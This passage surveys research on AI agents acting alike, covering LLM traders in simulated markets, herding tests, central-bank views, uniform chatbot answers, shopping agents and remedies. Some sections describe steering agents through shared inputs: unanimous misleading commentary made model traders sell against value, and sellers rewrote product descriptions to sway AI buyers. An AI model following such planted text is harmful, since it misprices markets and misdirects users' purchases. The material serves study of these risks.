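The second experiment simulated a market for 100 rounds. The share was worth $100 at first, $120 from round 33 and $90 from round 66. Copies of one model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite) traded alongside "noise traders", which bought and sold at random. The models saw recent prices, their own cash and shares, and a slightly inaccurate estimate of the share's true value. Ross and colleagues ran each combination five times.

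For each of the three models, the price stayed closer to the true value as the proportion of model traders rose. When every trader was a model, the average error was $1.33 for Gemini, $1.69 for Haiku and $2.10 for Sonnet. The formula predicts this ranking, because Gemini placed the largest orders per dollar of mispricing and Sonnet the smallest.

This was an easy test, because the models knew roughly what the share was worth and the noise traders knew nothing. A very short program that bought below the estimate and sold above it would also have improved on random trading. Still, the experiment shows that correlated trading isn't harmful in itself. If every trader correctly sees that a share is underpriced, their combined buying corrects the price faster.

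### When every trader read the same bad advice

In the third experiment, each model trader also read eight pieces of market commentary every round. In one condition, the commentary was generic and pointed in different directions. In the other, all eight pieces claimed that the displayed estimate was 25–30% too high and told traders to use a lower figure.

With generic commentary, every order the models placed pushed the price in the right direction. With misleading commentary, the pricing error grew with the proportion of model traders until it was five to seven times as large as in a market of noise traders alone. In markets made up entirely of models, only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's pushed the price in the right direction.

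Some traders could respond to a rise in the share's value by selling it. Suppose the price is still $100 when the true value jumps to $120. A trader who trusts the estimate buys. A trader who believes the commentary reduces the estimate to between $92 (120/1.3) and $96 (120/1.25), and sells because the share seems overpriced. The price then falls when it should rise by $20. If every trader used the lower figure, the price would settle 20–23% below the true value.

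Sonnet, the most capable of the three models, did worst, which fits the paper's title. But the commentary both argued for a lower value and instructed traders to use it, so the experiment doesn't show whether the traders were persuaded or just followed the instruction. A more capable model may do worse because it follows instructions more faithfully.

The market was also simpler than a real one in ways that made the failure more likely. It had only one asset, and Ross and colleagues made the commentary unanimous and included no informed trader who didn't see it. Real investors read conflicting views and can check a company's accounts, and some make a living betting against overreactions. The experiment also ran each condition only three times and had no human traders, who might also have sold after reading eight warnings in a row.

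### Shared information as a common cause

Each of these markets contained only one kind of model at a time, but all three kinds went wrong on the same commentary, so mixing them would probably not have helped much. Ross and colleagues explain why by dividing the remainder into a part shared within a model family, a part shared by all traders and a part unique to each trader. If these account for 30%, 20% and 50% of the variance, the correlation is 0.5 between two traders from the same family and 0.2 between two from different families. Using many families therefore cannot reduce the correlation below 0.2.

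Misleading commentary that everyone reads increases the part shared by all traders, and identical starting holdings can too. In the simulation, every trader started with the same cash and shares, so traders tended to reach their limits at about the same time, whichever model they used.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) points out that when many agents share a model, an attack on it may cost no more than an attack on one agent, while the possible gain grows with the number of agents. The same reasoning applies to planting a false story in a news feed that many agents read.

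### Models herd less than professionals

Traders can also act alike because they copy each other. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested language models for herding, which they define as ignoring one's own information to follow the market. They repeated an experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino ran with 32 financial professionals and published in 2009.

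A share is worth either 0 or 100, and trading starts at 50. Each trader gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time, with white indicating a high value and blue a low one. The trader also sees the price and all earlier trades, and decides in advance what to do after each signal. In one version, everyone knows that traders have information, so the price adjusts fully to each trade and traders always do best by following their own signals.

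In the other version, there is only a 15% chance that anyone has information. The market maker, who sets the price, doesn't know whether anyone does, so it adjusts the price slowly. Traders who receive a signal know that earlier trades probably reflected real information too, so they can profit by following the crowd.

Hansen and Lee used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. The table shows the average results from Hansen and Lee (2026), an updated version of the paper. The professionals' figures in the last two rows are partly estimates.

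| Share of decisions | Professionals, full adjustment | Models, full adjustment | Professionals, slow adjustment | Models, slow adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed own signal | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Followed one signal, did nothing after the other | 20% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Followed earlier trades whatever the signal | 5% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Went against earlier trades whatever the signal | 9% | 9% | 2% | 0% |

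The models avoided herding largely because they ignored what other traders had done. In one session with slow adjustment, earlier traders had bought four times and sold once, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 valued the share at 70 after a white signal and 30 after a blue one, which is right only for someone who hasn't seen the earlier trades. Four buys and one sale suggest three more white signals than blue, and a trader's own blue signal reduces the difference to two. Each extra white signal multiplies the odds of a high value by 0.7/0.3, so the odds are about 5.4 to 1 and the share is worth about 84, or 83 after allowing for the few traders who act at random. Buying at 62 was therefore right with either signal.

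Traders who ignore each other can still act alike. An agent that never values the share above 70 will sell at any price above 70, whatever its signal, and so will every other agent that reasons the same way. In most of their explanations, the models valued the share using only the private signal, and this shared method led them to act alike without copying each other. Hansen and Lee think this reliance on the private signal is why models sometimes traded against the market when prices adjusted fully.

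Changing the signal's colours produced a clearer shared error. When green meant a high value and red a low one, the models followed the signal in 99% of decisions. When Hansen and Lee reversed the colours, this fell to 51%, and in a quarter of decisions the models bought on bad news and sold on good. All of these errors came from Claude 3.5, which got every decision backwards, so a market made up of its copies would have traded unanimously in the wrong direction. Claude 3.7 was unaffected, so newer models may be less prone to this mistake.

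The models' reluctance to herd may also disappear when money is at stake. Hansen and Lee told them when following the crowd was the most profitable choice, to imitate the tuning a trading firm might do. The models then herded in 47% of decisions in the version with slow adjustment, and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 lire, the experiment's currency.

Hansen and Lee suggest that AI traders could make markets less prone to bubbles because they rely on private information. But their experiment gave each trader a separate signal, so following it kept most of their errors independent. Ross and colleagues gave every trader the same commentary, and following it moved them all in the same direction. The two results are compatible because the models in both experiments relied heavily on the information they were given, which is safe only when that information comes from separate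 sources. Hansen and Lee say that their definition of herding is narrower than the worry about many firms using similar models, which they did not test.

### Other simulated markets

Experiments disagree on whether language-model traders price assets well. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) tested models in a kind of market where people tend to produce bubbles and crashes, and reports that the models mostly kept prices near the true value, both when all the traders used the same model and when different models competed. But *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) describes bubbles among AI traders. It attributes the traders' human-like tendencies to human writing in the training data, and proposes that regulators could require stabilizing instructions in agents' prompts.

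In a double auction, buyers and sellers both announce prices, and human traders usually settle quickly near the price at which supply equals demand. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that markets of language models settled near this price less well than human markets did, and that models from different families traded very differently. These differences could limit how closely traders in a market with several families move together.

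*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) feeds models' recorded decisions into a simulated market to find how many agents it takes for correlated trading to cause a crash. It also tests the controls that market rules require. None of the academic trading systems it rated had any of these controls.

### What financial authorities say

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, warns in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) that AI could lead firms to take increasingly correlated positions. This could happen because many firms use the same few models or data sets, or because they separately arrive at similar designs. The committee is most concerned about the effects of many firms having to sell at once.

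For example, suppose a fund buys $100 of shares with $20 of its own money and $80 of borrowed money. If the shares fall 10%, the fund has $90 of shares and $10 of its own money. To get back to $5 of shares for every dollar of its own, it must sell $40 of shares. A market can absorb such a sale from one fund, but if many funds hold the same shares, their sales push the price down further and force more sales. Each fund may have managed its own risk sensibly without considering what the others would do.

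The Bank of England also describes ways AI could make markets safer. Better risk management could leave fewer firms exposed to sudden price falls, and investment managers could offer more customized portfolios, which might make holdings less alike. The Bank does not estimate which effects would be larger.

The House of Commons Treasury Committee has called on the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks caused by AI. It also accused the Bank of a "wait and see" approach. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor, rejects that description in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), but agrees that stress tests are valuable. She says the Bank is analysing scenarios for AI investment and adoption, adding AI to tests of firms' cyber defences and operations, and working with foreign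 counterparts on simulations of when AI traders might herd.

The simulations come closest to the problem that Ross and colleagues studied, but Breeden describes them as research, not as a test that firms must take. A test of correlated trading would have to give the same misleading news to many firms' agents and compare their orders. Checking one firm at a time could miss the problem, because each order might be acceptable on its own. Ross and colleagues similarly recommend auditing how populations of models behave together.

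Nagaraj and Lee, both Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, argue that monitoring cannot remove the risk from a shared model, and that firms must limit their dependence on any one base model beforehand. Their argument is mathematical, uses illustrative numbers, and in parts assumes that some harmful actions can't be stopped or reversed once an agent decides on them. Limiting dependence on one model would help with errors that come from the model itself, but would help less with bad commentary, which misled all three models in Ross and colleagues' experiment.

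Existing law may not cover the problem either. Reed and colleagues argue that competition law deters people from coordinating, but that agents with overlapping training could reach the same strategy without any agreement. Their further claim that correlated behaviour by humans is always intentional is too strong, because Treynor's students made the same error about the beans unintentionally.

### How much real trading agents do

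Correlated trading by algorithms is older than language models. Ross and colleagues cite the Flash Crash of 2010, which briefly cut the value of shares by nearly $1 trillion, as an example of algorithms with similar rules acting together. None of the studies or official documents discussed here attributes a comparable event to language-model agents.

The Bank of England's 2025 document suggests one reason. High-frequency trading firms and hedge funds that trade by formula mostly built their own models, including older kinds such as decision trees, and no single technique was best at everything. Firms that used more complex models generally kept fixed rules and a person in charge. Fully autonomous trading was still experimental, partly because such models behave unpredictably in conditions unlike those in their training data. In a 2024 survey of UK financial services, firms described only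 2% of their uses of AI as fully autonomous, although 55% involved some automated decisions.

These figures are old for a fast-moving technology. In April 2026, Breeden, the deputy governor, wrote that financial firms had not yet adopted generative AI or AI agents in a way that threatened the whole system, but that the risk could grow quickly. In the June speech *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), Breeden said that AI was "reshaping finance at speed". According to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*, Breeden also said that having a person check everything an agent does was unlikely to be realistic, and warned of greater volatility if autonomous traders respond alike in uncertain times.

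*Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of research on such agents, notes that nobody has studied how large numbers of them affect a market. It identifies simultaneous selling as one plausible danger, for instance if agents using similar models set their automatic sell orders at similar prices.

Counting autonomous traders could also understate how much investors rely on the same models. An analyst who asks a chatbot to assess a company and then places the order herself would be counted as a human trader, but if thousands of analysts ask the same model, their orders may reflect the same mistakes.

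## Everyday choices put to the same few models

The simulated traders who sold on bad commentary were making a mistake, but agents can also do harm by acting alike when none of them is mistaken. This can happen when a choice, such as a route, a restaurant or a career, becomes less valuable as more people make it.

Suppose 1,000 agents each plan a drive for their user, and two equally good roads lead to town. Each road takes 10 minutes, plus one minute for every 50 cars on it. If each agent tosses a coin, about 500 cars take each road, give or take 16 (√(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5)), and the average trip takes 20 minutes. If all the agents run on one model that breaks ties by picking the first road on the list, all 1,000 cars take that road and the trip takes 30 minutes.

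Even partly correlated choices lengthen the average trip. When one road carries d cars more than 500, the average trip takes 20 + d²/25,000 minutes. If any two agents' choices have correlation r, the average value of d² is 250 × (1 + 999r), by the same calculation that gives the variance of a correlated crowd's average. The trip therefore takes about 20 + 10r minutes on average, or 23 minutes for r = 0.3. An evaluator who tested a single agent would find no fault, because either road is a correct answer.

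### How alike the answers are

The same problem can arise whenever people ask a model for something that has many acceptable answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,070 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot, such as requests for a motto or a product description. They put 100 of these requests to more than 70 models and report detailed results for 25 of the models, each of which answered every request 50 times. They measured how similar two answers were with an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. Answers to unrelated requests typically score 0.1 to 0.2, and identical answers score 1.

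In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most of them compared it to a river.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two answers to the same request will look similar because they share a topic and a format. When they compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, 20–32% of the pairs still scored above 0.8 for similarity. Jiang and colleagues' pairs passed that level two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains, but Jiang and colleagues had no human answers to show how much similarity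 is normal. Their choice of time as a topic also favoured their finding, since it was one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues tried.

Even in the critics' own count, 80.5% of 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models used a river, so two users who each asked for one would both get a river about 65% of the time (0.805²). For harm that comes from sameness, a count like this is more informative than a similarity score because it measures how often people get the same thing.

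Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, supply a human comparison. They gave three standard creativity tests to 102 people and to seven models from seven different developers. The table shows the average distance between two respondents' answers, where 0 means identical:

| Test | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| List creative uses for a common object | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Write a chain of words, each suggested by the last | 0.53 | 0.84 |
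| List ten unrelated words | 0.67 | 0.82 |

Individually, the models' answers were about as original as people's, so a user who saw only one model's answer would have no reason to suspect a problem. When Wenger and Kenett looked only at one-word uses for an object, which rules out most differences in style, the gap in variety between models and people narrowed but remained (0.71 for models and 0.85 for people). Five of Meta's Llama models gave answers almost as varied as those of unrelated models. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, though the river count suggests that newer ones also strongly favour certain answers.

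Everyday advice may be just as uniform. *When every AI model gives the same advice* (Neely, 2026) describes an experiment in which Cody Collier put everyday questions to 65 models from 30 companies. By this account, the models overwhelmingly recommended the same life-changing book, computer science as a subject to study and index funds as an investment. When Collier told them to avoid the obvious answer, they converged on a second one. Neely adds that someone else counted Collier's data again and got slightly different figures but the same pattern.

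Models agree less on other questions. Magic Numbers' *AI Model Groupthink* (2026) describes an informal test in which 12 mostly small models gave their top three answers to questions on topics such as books and sights. Scores for how closely each model's list matched the consensus of the other eleven ranged from 0.32 to 0.59, where 1 is a perfect match.

### What shopping agents buy

When agents spend money, their shared preferences lead to shared actions. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*. An agent saw eight real products of one kind, such as staplers or toothpaste, in two rows of four, and had to buy one that would suit a typical person. The researchers shuffled the products' positions and varied their prices, ratings and labels such as "Sponsored".

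Purchases often concentrated on a few products. When shopping for a fitness watch, Claude Sonnet 4 bought the same Fitbit 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each bought it about 25% of the time. Some brands of stapler never sold.

Position on the page had a large effect. Allouah and colleagues fitted a standard model of consumer choice, in which

chance of buying product j = e^(Uⱼ) / (e^(U₁) + e^(U₂) + … + e^(U₈))

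Here Uⱼ is the product's appeal, the sum of the effects of its price, rating, reviews, labels and position. For GPT-4.1, being in the top row added 1.045 to Uⱼ, which makes a product 2.8 times as likely to sell as an identical one directly below it. Being in the first column added 1.122 compared with the last. If all eight products were identical, GPT-4.1 would buy the one at the top left about 37% of the time, instead of 12.5%.

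When products are equally good, each buyer still gets a good one, but the agent's tie-breaking rule decides which seller gets the money. Using several models would help a little, because Claude preferred the middle columns and Gemini the right-hand ones. But all three models preferred the top row, and telling an agent to ignore position made no significant difference.

A developer can also redirect purchases without meaning to. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, large shares of sales in the mock shop moved between products, and the model switched from favoring products in the bottom row to favoring those in the top row. Human shoppers change their habits at different times, but if most of them delegated shopping to one model, an update could shift their purchases overnight.

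Sellers can exploit shared preferences too. Allouah and colleagues had another AI agent rewrite a product's description to appeal to AI buyers. A single rewrite significantly raised the product's market share in a quarter of the experiments, and the average gain was between 2.5 and 6 percentage points, depending on the buyer's model. Wording that works on one copy of a model will probably work on the others.

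The agents in these experiments had no information about their users. Real agents could use a person's past purchases, which should make their choices more varied. How much concentration matters depends on the product. If a factory can make more watches, buyers lose little when everyone picks the same one, and the harm falls mainly on rival sellers and anyone who would later have preferred their products. If the agents all try to book the same hotel room, most of their users lose out immediately.

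### Why competition rewards being different

People have a reason to choose differently when making the same choice as everyone else hurts them. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) illustrates this with Scattergories, a word game in which players name, say, a fish beginning with S and score only if nobody else gives the same answer. If Bob is secretly using ChatGPT, Alice may do better with another chatbot, even if its answers are slightly worse.

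In Raghavan's formal model, an AI tool ranks possible outputs from most to least likely. Users can make its output more or less random by changing the prompt or settings, but they can't change the order. An output is worth less to each producer as more people produce it.

Suppose two illustrators use the same tool to design a greeting card. A dog card would sell 1,000 copies and a heron card 600, and if both illustrators draw the same animal, they split its sales. The tool favours dogs, so each illustrator can set the chance of a dog, p, anywhere from 50% to 100%. Neither gains by changing p when the two animals are expected to sell equally well:

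1,000(1 − p/2) = 600(1 + p)/2

This gives p = 87.5%.

| What the illustrators do | Chance of a dog | Average total sales |
|---|---|---|
| Both always take the tool's favourite | 100% | 1,000 |
| Each does what is best for itself | 87.5% | 1,125 |
| Both use the probability that is best for the pair | 62.5% | 1,225 |
| One draws a dog and the other a heron | – | 1,600 |

With three illustrators, the chance of a dog falls to about 73%, so stronger competition produces more variety. But the group would still do better with more variety, because each illustrator ignores the sales it takes from the others. Raghavan proves both results more generally. The best outcome, one card of each kind, requires something that makes the two illustrators behave differently, such as different tools.

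Raghavan also had language models play Scattergories and found that the best model depended on how much competition it faced. A benchmark that scores models one at a time could therefore misrank them for people who compete with each other. In these games, switching models changed the answers much more than rewording the prompt did. Wenger and Kenett's result for the Llama models points the other way, so whether a different model gives meaningfully different answers seems to depend on the task.

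Raghavan concludes that competition makes lasting homogenization unlikely in markets that reward novelty. This seems right for illustrators, who soon notice slow sales. The conclusion is less reassuring for students who follow the same advice about what to study, because they may not discover for years that the field is crowded.

### Copies that learn together

Identical agents may be unable to become different even when they would benefit from it. *The Symmetry Trap*, by Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues, analyses agents that start out identical and learn in the same way, in games where players should make different choices.

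Suppose two delivery agents share two loading bays, and each gains 1 point if they use different bays and nothing if they collide. One uses the first bay with probability p and the other with probability q, so each expects to gain p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. A common way of learning is to adjust each probability in proportion to how much the change would help, at some rate η:

change in p = η(1 − 2q)

change in q = η(1 − 2p)

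If both start at 0.6, each finds the first bay too crowded and uses it less. They make the same adjustments, so both settle at 0.5 and collide half the time. But subtracting the second equation from the first shows that any gap between them grows:

change in (p − q) = 2η(p − q)

If one agent starts at 0.60 and the other at 0.59, the gap widens until they always use different bays and never collide. If the agents are identical, the gap starts at zero and stays there, because it grows only by doubling.

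In this small game, any initial difference is enough, given time. But for the systems they study, Karuturi and colleagues derive a minimum difference below which the agents stay trapped. They report the effect in simple learning agents, in language models that repeatedly play Hawk–Dove (a game in which aggression pays only if the other player gives way), and in simulated firms that decide how much to produce. The argument holds only if the copies make the same adjustments. Copies that each learned from their own experience would probably diverge.

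Copies that can't take different roles may do best by acting alike. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022) gives an example with ten robots. They earn 1 if all of them choose action a, slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b and the other nine choose c, and nothing otherwise. If each robot follows the same random rule, choosing b a tenth of the time and c otherwise, exactly one will choose b only 39% of the time. If they all choose a every time, they always earn 1, which is far more on average.

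### Making agents choose differently

The simplest remedy is for each agent to choose at random among equally good options. Randomness made agents less accurate in the prediction markets, but it does no harm when two roads are equally good. The agents need separate sources of randomness, just as employers who pick a hiring model at random must each pick separately.

In Artificial Wasteland's *The Same Dice*, a hobbyist experiment from November 2026, 40 copies of one Claude model each chose a number from 1 to 100, and all chose 37. When the instructions asked for a number that few of the others would choose, most copies looked for a source of randomness and found a session identifier. But every copy saw the same identifier, and 18 of the 40 chose 60. When warned that the identifier was shared, many chose 58 or 86 instead. When each copy had a private token or could run a command on a computer,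 their choices were about as spread out as real dice rolls.

Private information can also lead the models to give different people different advice. According to Neely, Collier found that the models' advice changed when users supplied details of their own situation or a random number to choose with. Unlike a random number, private details can also improve the advice, but they won't produce different advice for two people in the same situation who want the same scarce thing.

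Asking models to be creative makes their answers somewhat more varied. Wenger and Kenett told models to be as original and bold as possible and promised them $200 for the highest score. The average distance between the models' answers rose from 0.46 to 0.58, still well below the 0.74 for people. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that prompting reliably made answers more varied. Prompting may not be enough when copies of a model need to give different answers, since they can all give the same unusual one.

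Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, compared the preferences of 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India with the responses of 21 models. People varied widely on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from security to self-expression. For example, after a loss, one person may want a reply that affirms their faith, while another may want a secular one. In English, all 21 models leaned towards secular values and self-expression, a combination that matched only 41% of people's preferences. Developers could instead train models on more varied preferences.

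The usual way of collecting preferences can't correct this. Developers ask people to choose among a few responses that a model has generated separately, and the response someone wants may not be among them. Only 15% of sets of four such responses included one with traditional values. A model that gave such a response 4% of the time would produce about the same result (1 − 0.96⁴ ≈ 0.15). Adding other models with the same leaning doesn't change that percentage much.

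To address this, Zhang and colleagues asked one model for four responses at once that represent diverse values. This raised the share of sets with a traditional response from 15% to 60%. Models trained on such sets learned all four kinds of values better than models trained on separately generated responses, even when those came from 21 different models. The researchers used the method to collect the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by people in the five countries.

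The dataset should help models give different answers to people who want different things. It doesn't solve the two-road problem, where everyone wants the same thing and the agents need to split up. To do that, they need private randomness, a way to communicate, or a service that assigns each of them a road.

### When people want agreement

Some choices work best when everyone makes the same one. Two people who have lost each other in a city will meet only if they go to the same place, and programs can exchange files only if they use the same format. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) studies games of this kind and measures success by the probability that two players make the same choice. If 80% of agents would go to the station, two of them would meet there 64% of the time. Matching that often would be a poor result for two illustrators, whose work is supposed to differ.

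Agreement is also welcome on questions with one right answer, such as the dose of a medicine, provided the shared answer is correct. Uniform advice can even be better when it concerns money. *Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) followed US investors whose wealth-management platform introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini. Those who adopted it moved 7.6 percentage points more of their investment into index funds relative to individual shares. This reduced the return they lost through poor diversification by 0.43 percentage points on average, and by 1.01 points for the least diversified. An index fund spreads money across a whole market, so investors who all follow this advice don't crowd into one company's shares, as they would if an assistant recommended the same stock to everyone.

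Other advice is useful until too many people take it. *the ais seem like eas a quick look at two prompts* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that when ten models were asked where they would give money, they mostly answered like effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways to do good. Recommending the same charities to many donors helps as long as those charities can use more money well. After that, the next donor would do more good by giving to a charity the models don't mention.
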